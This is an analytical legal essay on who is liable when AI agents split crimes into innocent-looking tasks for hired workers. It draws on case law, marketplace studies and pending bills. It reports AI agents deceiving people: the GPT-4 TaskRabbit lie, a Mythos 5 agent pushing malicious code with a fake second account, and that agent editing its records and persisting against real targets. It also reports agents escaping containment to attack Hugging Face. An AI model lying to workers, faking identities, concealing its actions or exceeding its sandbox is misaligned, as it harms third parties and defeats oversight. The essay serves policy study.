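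The owner's liability is already wider under civil law than under criminal law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its website chatbot, although the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The manufacturer in the invoice fraud may therefore be able to recover its $180,000 from the owner, or at least whatever part of it reached him, even if no one is guilty of a crime.

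### How people divide the blame between a user and an AI

Jurors might not want to blame this owner much. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 online participants a story very like his, in which a user told an AI system to generate money and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role in the losses at 80 on average and the user's at 42. Their average blame ratings were 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

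A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the human had decided:

| What the human chose | AI as cause | Human as cause | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Only the goal | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Neither | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The choice of means seems to explain most of the difference. Once the AI had chosen to hack, it hardly mattered whether the human had set the goal. Still, a score of 50 is substantial for a user whose only instruction was harmless, and participants in the first experiment disagreed widely about how much blame he deserved.

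Other results in the paper are less favorable to people lower in the chain. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even where the two had performed the same action. That human knew he was hacking, so he is a poor comparison for Eli, but the result suggests that people look for a human to hold responsible when one is available. Participants gave the user, but not the AI, a smaller causal role when the story included the developer, so a user's lawyer would have a reason to bring up the developer.

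These are survey ratings, whereas a jury would hear evidence and legal instructions. But they suggest a practical problem for this view, because in the hard version of the fraud people put most of the blame on the AI, the only party that no court can punish.

### Developers

A company that sells an agent to millions of people does not intend to help with any particular fraud, so it is not an accessory to one. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the app Replika he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." A human who said this to Chail might well have been guilty of encouraging him. The judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 did not focus on the liability of the company behind the chatbot.

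Negligence is more promising. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a discussion in Washington in October 2026 that the legal focus should be on the company's conduct, since "the lawyers aren't coming for the model" (reported by Keith, 2026, in *Panel*). A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and a legally recognised injury caused by that failure.

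The low liability that Krook assigns to developers depends on their being able to say that nobody expected an agent to commit crimes unprompted, which is now hard to say. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hawthorne (2026), in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, notes that leaders of prominent AI companies have said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not prevent agents from taking unauthorised actions, and that these actions may harm third parties.

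Such statements help both sides in a lawsuit. A developer whose chief executive has made one can hardly call the danger unforeseeable, but it can argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. The dispute then becomes whether it was reasonable to release the agent at all, or to let it spend money and hire people without human approval. The developer could also argue that hacking by a model in training differs in kind from invoice fraud by a finished product. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and the parties can dispute how broadly to define that kind.

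The objection from unforeseeable behaviour is also weaker for developers than for users, because of scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100,000 jobs leads an agent to commit a crime. A user who gives the agent one job faces a 0.001% chance of a crime and can reasonably ignore it. A developer whose customers give the agent 10 million jobs should expect about 100 crimes, even though it can't predict which jobs will lead to them.

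Two legal obstacles remain. Criminal negligence mostly concerns death and injury, so a careless developer would seldom commit a crime if the only harm was financial. American courts are also often reluctant to award negligence damages to strangers who have lost only money, such as the manufacturer. Some members of Congress want to make civil claims easier. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* describes the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a House proposal that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

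Krook goes further and proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. A single $180,000 fraud is presumably not systemic, though a thousand frauds caused by the same flaw might be. American law has a precedent for punishing executives without proof of a guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rodents got into a warehouse where the company stored food. He was guilty because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, although the Court accepted that an executive who was powerless to do so would have a defence. That defence partly satisfies Hart. The fine was only $250, which made the rule easier to accept, and it may not seem fair if the penalty is prison.

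### Platforms

Splitting up the tasks makes each worker less suspicious, but a marketplace may see several of the warning signs together. For example, it could notice if one account was looking for a nominee director, someone to forward money and someone to keep laptops at home.

Checking jobs one at a time would achieve much less. RentAHuman, the marketplace for AI agents, has listed jobs such as taking a photograph and attending a meeting, according to Krook, and Dev's job would look normal among them. Researchers have tested screening rules on the site's job posts, but the case for screening accounts, with a human reviewing suspicious combinations of jobs, is stronger. A plan spread over several marketplaces would still be hard to detect.

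Identity checks are the natural answer to the objection about anonymous users. The mental state the law requires of a user matters little if nobody can find the person behind the agent. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026 as S. 5051, would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a list of vetted suppliers of agent software. People could use the list to establish human ownership of an agent, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. But the bill's main purpose is to let people's agents into the biggest websites. The draft's duties for platforms applied to services with more than 50 million American users a month, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, so a small marketplace for hiring people would presumably escape them.

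Keeping records is the cheapest of the three measures and perhaps the most useful to the workers. A complete set of messages could show that the agent told Eli he was carrying contracts and that he had no reason to doubt it. It could also show that Ben asked whether the money was stolen and took the job after a suspiciously vague reply.

Banks already work under rules of this kind. American law requires them to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions, and a bank that willfully fails to do so commits an offence even if it took no part in the customer's crime. A similar offence for hiring platforms would punish an omission that the platform could have avoided. Honest customers would lose some privacy, however, and small platforms would have to pay for the checks.

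### Adding up what an organisation knows

Companies divided knowledge among their employees long before AI agents existed. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by giving a teller several cheques for less than $10,000 each. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals above that sum but didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, approved this use of collective knowledge, reasoning that a company that divides its work into small parts should be treated as knowing everything its employees know between them.

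Later courts have been wary of relying on collective knowledge. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a collective knowledge instruction in a civil case about false claims by a government contractor, SAIC, because it allowed the jury to find guilty knowledge without finding any employee who had it. *Bank of New England* is also narrower than its best-known passage implies, because the offence required willfulness as well as knowledge, and the court looked for separate evidence of willfulness.

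The doctrine would be difficult to apply to the invoice fraud, even though it seems to address task fragmentation. Courts attribute employees' knowledge to a company because the employees learn things while doing the company's work, whereas Ana and Eli are strangers who each did one job. Even if a court combined what the five workers knew, the total might be only a collection of odd facts, since none of them knew that the invoices were false. The AI agent did have that information, but if everything stored in an agent counted as its owner's knowledge, the owner would "know" about any crime it committed, and the knowledge requirement would no longer protect him. Even then, he would lack the intention that fraud requires.

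The doctrine also gives no basis for attributing Ben's suspicions to Eli, because it attributes the workers' knowledge only to the organisation.

A newer Australian theory, which the legal scholar Elise Bant calls "systems intentionality", seems to fit better. On her account, a court can find a company's intentions in the systems it designs and operates, without first finding a manager who had them. Justice Edelman drew on the idea in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a High Court of Australia decision about a vocational college whose students took out government loans. The college had used two checks to catch students who were unsuitable or whom recruiters had signed up improperly. It removed the checks despite knowing of these risks, and enrolments rose. The High Court upheld the findings that the college had acted unconscionably and that a senior executive involved in the conduct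 was liable.

The recruiters' misconduct was a risk of the system the college had chosen to run. Similarly, a company might give its agents ambitious revenue targets, let them hire strangers, switch off the approval step because it slows the agents down, and keep running them after complaints about false invoices. A court could infer the company's attitude to fraud from that pattern, regardless of what the hired people knew and without pretending that the agent had a mind. The theory might also apply to a developer that tests its agent, finds that it sometimes commits fraud, and releases it unchanged.

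It would do little to make the owner liable in the hard version, because one vague instruction followed by one unexpected result is hardly a system. The Australian case was also civil, and unconscionable conduct does not require proof of a dishonest intention, so a criminal court would have to go considerably further.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would make some operators and developers of AI agents criminally liable. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As Dickinson Wright explains, computer crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything.

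MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two fault standards. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking.

The standard for developers is close to negligence. Since the incidents of 2026, all makers of the most capable agents have had reason to know that such systems can hack, so most cases would probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

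MeriTalk's wording of the operator's standard is odder, because it isn't clear how software could be reckless. If "reckless" describes the agent, an operator who had no reason to expect trouble could be convicted because of how the agent behaved. Hawley seems to have meant something fairer. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which makes liability depend on the user's own state of mind.

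The bill covers committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such offences. The bill does not cover the invoice fraud, because the agent sent false bills and hired people but did not break into a computer. It might apply if whoever was operating Chloe's laptops used them to enter a network without permission. Even then, it would target the operator and the developer, and the reported provisions do not mention people whom an agent hires.

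Reports differ on whether the senators formally introduced the bill that day. Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they did, while Dickinson Wright says only that they announced it. The bill had not become law by 9 November 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors may well have to start again. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain.

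### Open models and the limits of fines

Some developers publish their models for anybody to download, change and run on their own machines. They then can't watch what users do, correct a fault in every copy or switch an agent off. The panellists in Keith's report mentioned models modified by several parties as a case where liability is difficult to establish. It would be fair to ask what the original developer tested before release, but much less fair to blame it for a safeguard that someone else later removed. That person is the better target for blame, if anyone can find them. Platforms matter most when the model is open and the user is anonymous, because the agent still has to find and pay its workers somewhere.

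The usual penalty for a company is a fine, which can deter only up to the amount the company can pay. The legal scholar John Coffee called this limit the "deterrence trap" in 1981. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by leaving out a safeguard and has a 10% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make the omission unprofitable. If the company has only $100 million, it cannot pay a large enough fine, and a very large one may hurt employees who had nothing to do with the decision. This is part of the argument for also punishing executives who could have acted. Murphy has said that the heads of big AI companies should "face prison time" for the damage their products do.

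Companies can also try to pass the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause may decide whether the provider or the customer pays a civil claim, but it can't transfer criminal guilt, and it doesn't bind the manufacturer, which never agreed to it. The Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed compensation for American nuclear accidents since 1957. The insurance could pay the manufacturer even if the owner and all five workers were innocent, but it would not punish anybody.

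## Whether people hired by an AI agent would realise what they are part of

The four views depend on different assumptions about what hired people notice. Krook's gap exists only if no worker suspects enough to be liable. Willful blindness matters only if some workers have strong suspicions and avoid confirming them, and a carelessness offence is fair only if there were warning signs workers could have noticed. The less workers can notice, the stronger the case for focusing on users, developers and platforms.

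Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The nearest evidence comes from a study of job listings, two episodes in which an AI system lied to a person, and experiments on how people treat unwelcome information.

### What the jobs on RentAHuman look like

Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). Krook appears to be mistaken in saying that Matt Schlicht created it in 2025 as an offshoot of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

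Later that month, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job listings then publicly visible on the site. Two coders read every listing separately and marked whether it was relevant to security. They discussed the 24 they disagreed about and treated a listing as harmless if they still couldn't agree. Their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

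Software had posted 99 of the 303 listings (32.7%) through channels built for programs. Some used an API key, which lets a program post without opening the website, and others used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services. These jobs didn't necessarily come from AI agents, because a person can write a short script that uses an API key, and can approve every message an AI model sends. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation but doesn't show that an AI chose the jobs. The count can also miss automated posts, because an agent that controls an ordinary browser looks like a human visitor. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call 32.7% a lower bound on automated posting, though it isn't a lower bound on posting by autonomous AI.

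Workers on the site knew even less, since they have had no reliable way of telling whether a person, an agent or a simple script was hiring them. The site's data labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the software channels. In a later count, which iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* reports, 676 of 779 listings carried a human label, but the researcher behind the count warned that the public data couldn't confirm the labels.

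The coders sorted the suspicious listings into six classes. They didn't ask any workers what they thought, so the last column below is only an inference from the wording of the jobs.

| Class | Listings | Example | What a worker could probably tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Open verified accounts on a financial platform for $150 each | A good deal, since somebody else will control accounts in his name |
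| Impersonation | 4 | Pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings for $60 an hour | Nearly everything, since he deceives the employer himself |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | Phone a public library and confirm its opening hours | Almost nothing |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1 | That the popularity is fake, though he may not think it matters |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes for $60 | Probably that somebody wants to get past a security check |
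| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a link and prove his identity, for $3 to $5 | Perhaps that somebody is collecting bonuses improperly |

People hired for the jobs that most clearly involve wrongdoing would usually realise it. A man who attends interviews under another person's name knows he is deceiving someone, even if he knows nothing about the rest of the plan. The jobs in the largest class reveal the least, and it is also hardest to tell whether anything was wrong with them. Both coders, who were security researchers, counted a request to bring a man in Barcelona a cold soft drink at an exact time. They had all 303 listings and still couldn't tell whether such an errand served a harmful purpose, so the person carrying the drink couldn't have told either.

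Visible warning signs didn't keep applicants away. The passcode job attracted 79 applications, a listing related to the impersonation job attracted 72, and the one for financial accounts attracted 35. The applicants may have missed the signs or noticed them and not minded. The law treats these two cases very differently, but application counts don't show which is true. Some applicants may also have been bots or people who applied to everything.

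According to the study's summary, all six kinds of abuse were available for a median of $25 per worker, but that is the median for all listings, including harmless ones. The medians for the individual kinds range from $1 for social media manipulation to $60 an hour for impersonation, and the reconnaissance jobs paid about $10. Excessive pay is one of the few warning signs a worker can see without knowing anything about the plan. Ben's $9,000 for forwarding a payment should have made him stop and think, but $10 for a photograph is low pay and gives a worker no such warning.

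### How much suspicion a job on such a site deserves

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules, which looked for signs such as shared passwords, requests to continue on another messaging service, and very large numbers of cheap places. The rules flagged 52 listings, of which the coders considered 51 abusive and one innocent. That is impressive for such crude rules, but they were written after the listings had been labelled and then tested on the same listings, so they would probably do worse on new ones. The six classes also add up to only 35 listings, whereas there were 51 cases of abuse in the screening test, and Mehta and Deshkumar don't explain the difference.

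The rule about cheap bulk jobs produced 34 of the 51 correct flags, but a fragmented plan has little need for such jobs. Dev's request to photograph a reception area is for a single worker and mentions no passwords, so probably none of the seven rules would flag it.

Still, a sensible worker on this site should probably have started out fairly suspicious, because between 35 and 51 of the 303 listings (12% to 17%) were abusive. A red flag five times as common in abusive jobs as in honest ones should raise the worker's estimate that a job is abusive to roughly 40% to 50%, compared with about 5% in the earlier example, where only 1 job in 100 was criminal. So where somebody finds a job can matter as much as what the job looks like. But the 12% to 17% comes from a site in its first weeks, "abusive" is broader than "criminal", and very few workers would have known the figure.

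Workers on such a site may also get used to jobs with no apparent purpose. According to iProfesional, somebody in Porto accepted €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, although the listing gave no purpose. If people regularly earn money this way, an unexplained job will no longer seem suspicious to them. They may also hesitate to ask awkward questions about a job because jobs are scarce. Becher counted more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 open jobs in March, or about 52 workers for each job.

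### Two people who noticed something

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether he was talking to a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle itself. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told him it had a vision impairment, and he provided the answer.

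The worker guessed correctly, but a one-sentence lie was enough to make him drop his suspicion. It was a good lie because it explained what had made him curious. The episode shows less about autonomy, since a researcher acted as the model's web browser and carried out its commands. It also shows little about criminal knowledge, because the worker asked who was hiring him and had no particular reason to ask whether the job was illegal.

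The human fared better in the second, more recent episode. *Incident Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in July 2026 in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. One agent, powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found a real project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the challenge, and proposed a change to it that contained malicious code.

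Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student who was looking for projects to improve his CV, saw the change and posted a public warning. He told Reuters (2026) that the agent replied that the code was harmless, then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to agree with itself. Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical report, in which a summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would look independent. Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check the code and stood by his warning. The project's creator rejected the change "for security reasons".

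Demir and the project's creator were not contributors, because nobody had hired them, and they had advantages that Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli lack. The malicious part was in the code, where anyone with the skill could find it. Programmers who run open projects expect some strangers to submit harmful code. The argument was public, which let an outsider join, and neither man stood to lose a fee by refusing. Eli's envelope contains no malicious code, and nobody else reads the messages the agent sends him.

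Even with these advantages, Demir never realised that he was dealing with an AI. He thought it was human because it lied to him. AISI says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance.

The incident also supports one part of Krook's argument, because nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. An owner who types "raise money" might get an agent that invents cover stories by itself. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. Only 10 of the 122 runs involved actions outside the scope of the test. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific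 American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions involved.

AISI said in August that it didn't know how far the agent understood that its targets were real. By October, Constantin (2026) had reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model kept attacking the project even after it was told that real people ran it. She adds that, according to Anthropic, newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. It is still unknown how often an ordinary commercial agent would lie to a worker who asked a direct question.

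### Choosing not to find out

Demir checked when he could have walked away. Many people don't check even when it is free and takes a second.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) showed this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, an experiment with small sums of real money. In the basic version, one person chose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. About 74% chose the even split. In another version, the person could see their own payments but not the stranger's. A coin toss had decided whether the stranger's payments were the same as before or swapped, which would make the $6 option better for both people. The person could find out with one free click, but about 44% didn't. Among those whose hidden payments were the same as in the basic version, only about 38% chose the even split.

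The groups were small, with 19 people choosing in the basic version and 32 in the other, but later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. On average, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice affected somebody else. Generous behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when everybody received it.

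Some of the 40% who didn't look were presumably lazy or inattentive rather than looking for an excuse. But people who chose to look were about 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who got the information automatically. This fits the idea that people who care tend to look, and that some people avoid looking so that they don't have to care.

These findings make it hard to believe that every contributor who asked no questions was simply trusting, but they don't show that 40% of contributors would be willfully blind in law. Participants who didn't click were avoiding the truth, but the chance that the selfish option hurt the stranger was only one half. Simons reads "high probability" as more than that, so these people would have been reckless at most. The participants also risked no punishment, and clicking gave them true information, whereas Ben would be asking an agent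 that might lie to him.

Platforms can make a warning much harder for workers to avoid by showing it above every job that involves money transfers instead of putting it behind a link. If the platform also records that a worker saw the warning, a court will later have better evidence of what he knew.

### Whether other people can tell what a worker knew

Even if Ben had a definite state of mind, a jury would have to identify it afterwards. Shen and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people can do this in *Sorting Guilty Minds*. Participants read short stories in which a man caused some harm, and his state of mind varied between stories. They either judged how much punishment he deserved or sorted the stories into the Model Penal Code's categories of mental state.

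Lay people were fairly good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but they couldn't reliably tell knowing conduct from reckless conduct. This counts against the view that willful blindness already reaches many contributors, because both elements of that doctrine exist to keep recklessness out. The finding is more favourable to Dev and Eli, because their conduct is blameless and people usually recognise that. It also gives some support to negligence offences, which use a category that lay people seem to understand.

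Participants had an easier task than real jurors because they could read in the stories what John was thinking. A jury has to work this out in hindsight from messages, payments and his testimony. But jurors also hear argument from both sides and can discuss the evidence, which may help.

### How far a plan can be split

Some tasks, such as Ben's, look suspicious even to a worker who sees very little of the rest of the plan. The agent could make each payment less striking by sending $9,000 through each of twenty people. But it would then have to find twenty people willing to lend their accounts to a stranger, and twenty banks or branches would each have a chance to object.

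Useful instructions also tend to be specific, and the details can hint at their real purpose. An agent that wants a photograph of a firm's lobby might say it is collecting pictures of office interiors, but that doesn't explain why it has to be this firm's lobby, or why a picture from the firm's own website won't do. The agent can leave such details out, but then it may not get what it needs.

The results of the separate tasks also have to be combined. In the invoice fraud, software can do most of this because company papers, payments and photographs all arrive as data. But if a plan needs several physical objects in one place, somebody has to receive them there, and that person sees more than any of the couriers did. Workers can remain ignorant of the plan only as long as no task requires them to see how its parts are connected.

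Reliability is another limit. If each worker has a 90% chance of doing the job properly, a plan with 5 jobs has a 59% chance of getting them all done at the first attempt, and a plan with 20 jobs has a 12% chance. The agent can advertise a failed job again, but each new advertisement shows the job to more strangers and gives the platform another chance to review it. Work on RentAHuman seems to have been less reliable than the 90% assumed here. Only 37 of the 303 listings were marked "completed" when Mehta and Deshkumar collected them, and 35 of those 37 showed no worker assigned.

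AI agents are much better than human organisers at talking to the people they recruit. An agent can read a worker's profile, fit the cover story to them and answer their doubts at any hour. Fraudsters already use AI this way against people looking for work. *איבד את העבודה*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says they can fit each approach to the candidate's CV and hold thousands of conversations at once. Those job seekers are victims of the fraud, not its helpers, but the same methods would work on both.

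A cover story helps most when the task already looks fairly innocent. Chloe might accept a good explanation for the laptops and never think about them again. A story for Ben has to explain away the money, the fee and the secrecy, and the more elaborate it becomes, the odder it may seem that a trading firm would go to such trouble to use his account. So fragmentation probably hides a plan well from people who run errands or take photographs, but much less well from people who move money or pretend to be somebody else. Many crimes for profit need at least one person to do one of those last two tasks.

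### What the messages could prove

Stored messages could help to clear Eli or convict Ben, and an agent's record may contain more than messages. In the AISI case, the record included the model's plan to make its second account look independent. If a record similarly included the agent's decision to lie to Eli about the envelope, that would be strong evidence that it meant to deceive him.

Records of what an agent did or said can be incomplete. After Demir's warning, the Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, although Reuters could check his account against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. Eighteen of the RentAHuman listings flagged by the screening rules moved contact or payment off the platform, typically to WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat, where the marketplace would have no copy, so workers should probably keep their own screenshots.

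Someone also has to find the right messages. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' security tests and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. If somebody kept one worker's conversation, looking it up should be much easier than searching for an unknown crime. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check now whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, outside contacts and approvals.

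Money mules often say that they believed what they were told, and even a complete chat log can't settle whether they did, because reading a message doesn't mean believing it. But the log may contain a reply that makes little sense unless the worker had guessed what they were part of.

### The evidence that is missing

Very few people may have been hired by AI agents so far. Liteplo told reporters that people who run or use AI agents post most of the jobs on RentAHuman, and none of the four workers whom the newspaper El País interviewed had ever had a job from an AI, according to iProfesional. Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't see private messages between clients and workers, where a tailored cover story would appear. Their scenarios in which several workers unknowingly serve one scheme are hypothetical.

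Researchers could study this with a fairly simple experiment in which they hire people for harmless jobs taken from an imaginary fraud, vary the number of red flags, and tell some of them that an AI is hiring. Afterwards they could ask each person what he thought the job was for and how likely it was to be criminal. If most people in Ben's position put the likelihood at 70%, willful blindness would matter a great deal, but if they put it at 10%, he would usually be at most reckless. It would also be useful to know whether people trust an AI client more or less than a human one, since either is plausible.

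RentAHuman may already have some of the answers, in the messages from workers who became suspicious and asked what a job was for.

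## How much of the plan a contributor must know

Suppose a chat log proves that when Ben forwarded the manufacturer's $180,000, he had worked out that something criminal was going on, but thought it was tax evasion and had no idea that anybody had sent a false invoice. Whether this makes him a party to the fraud depends on how much of the plan the law requires him to know. If he must know of the final harm, task fragmentation protects almost everyone, because the agent never has to mention that harm. If he only has to know that some crime is involved, fragmentation protects far fewer people. English and American courts both require something between these extremes, but they differ on how much he must know.

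### The facts that make it a crime

The English starting point is *Johnson v Youden* (1950). A builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum, and took the extra money before he hired a firm of solicitors to handle the sale. The court cleared two of the firm's partners of aiding his offence because they didn't know about the payment. It held that a helper must know the "essential matters" that constitute the offence, but doesn't have to know that those facts amount to an offence.

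*R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016) confirms that a helper must still know the existing facts that make the act criminal. Without that knowledge, he doesn't have the required intention to assist. The solicitors are a good precedent for Ana, who became a director in name only. They did ordinary legal work for a sale without being told the fact that made it illegal. If Ana believed the foreign investor was real, she is in much the same position, although she had more reason to be suspicious.

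The rule protects helpers even when the main offence carries strict liability. According to Hughes and Toulson, the helper must still know the facts that make the act prohibited. A legislature could therefore make the owner strictly liable for false invoices sent in his name without making Ana liable for helping him.

Ben can't, however, avoid liability by saying that he had never heard of the owner. According to guidance from the Criminal Bar Association (2016), the helper need not have met or communicated with the person who commits the crime, and prosecutors need not identify that person as long as they can prove the crime itself. A worker who knew about the crime can therefore be convicted even if the user is anonymous.

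Being indifferent to whether the fraud succeeded also wouldn't help Ben in England. Hughes and Toulson distinguish intention from desire. In their example, someone who supplies a weapon to help another person commit a crime can be an accessory even if he has no further interest in what happens. The American requirement of purpose is usually more favourable to Ben.

### The type of crime

The essential-matters rule doesn't settle how specific the knowledge must be. In *R v Bainbridge* (1959), the defendant had bought oxygen-cutting equipment that thieves used about six weeks later to break into a bank. He said he had suspected it was for something illegal, perhaps breaking up stolen goods, but had known nothing about a break-in. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction. It held that he had to know the thieves intended a crime of the type they went on to commit. Knowing only that they planned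 something illegal would not have been enough, but he didn't need to know which building they would enter, or when.

Ben's guess about tax resembles Bainbridge's story about stolen goods. A jury that believes Ben can convict him as an accessory to the invoice fraud only if tax evasion is the same type of crime. The two could count as one type because both are dishonest ways of getting money, or as different types because tax evasion cheats the state and invoice fraud cheats a business. The judges in *Bainbridge* gave no test for whether two crimes are of the same type. The more broadly a court defines a type, the less workers are protected by the plan being split into separate tasks.

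The next important case, *R v Maxwell* (Dilhorne, Hailsham and colleagues, 1978), loosened the rule further. James Maxwell belonged to the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF), a banned paramilitary group in Northern Ireland. In January 1976 a man told him to guide another car to a country pub, the Crosskeys Inn, and then go home. Maxwell led the car there and drove on past the pub. Somebody from the second car then left a pipe bomb in the hallway, with 30 to 40 people in the bar. The owner's son pulled out the burning fuse, so the bomb didn't explode. Maxwell told the police, "I knew something was on but nobody told me what it was."

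Maxwell's lawyer argued that nobody can aid a crime he doesn't know about, and that no evidence showed Maxwell knew of the bomb. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld his convictions. Morgan (2013) explains in *The Queen v Brian Shivers* that Maxwell had contemplated a limited number of crimes and intentionally helped, and that the men he helped had committed one of those crimes. He knew the methods of the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF), so he must have realised that a bombing was an obvious possibility.

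If Maxwell had suspected nothing, he would have been innocent even if he had driven the same route, because without any crime in mind he could not have intended to help with one. Showing another driver the way to a pub is as ordinary as delivering an envelope. Maxwell was guilty because of what he knew about the people giving him orders, and marketplace workers seldom know that much about their clients. Eli doesn't know who his client is or what it has done before, so even if the envelope made him uneasy, he could not come up with a short list of crimes it might involve.

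The remaining case is the worker who thinks a job is probably criminal and doesn't care what the crime is. Morgan's summary allows for a helper who gives the criminal a "completely blank cheque", but says that evidence of this would be exceptional. *Maxwell* doesn't clearly cover this worker, because the range of crimes he contemplates has no limit. *Bainbridge* counts against convicting him. It seems odd that he might be safer from conviction than somebody who had only two crimes in mind. But if the range didn't need a limit, a man who thought he was helping with a minor swindle could be guilty of murder.

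### When the knowledge arrives

Contributors may also learn the truth halfway through a job, or after it. In the case Morgan decided, two gunmen killed two soldiers outside a barracks in Northern Ireland in 2009. The trial judge found that Brian Shivers had set fire to the car used in the attack, and convicted him of murder. The appeal court quashed the conviction because the trial judge had not decided when Shivers learned of the plan. Someone who helps only after a murder, even with full knowledge of it, isn't guilty of the murder, though they may be guilty of a separate offence. Another judge acquitted Shivers at a retrial.

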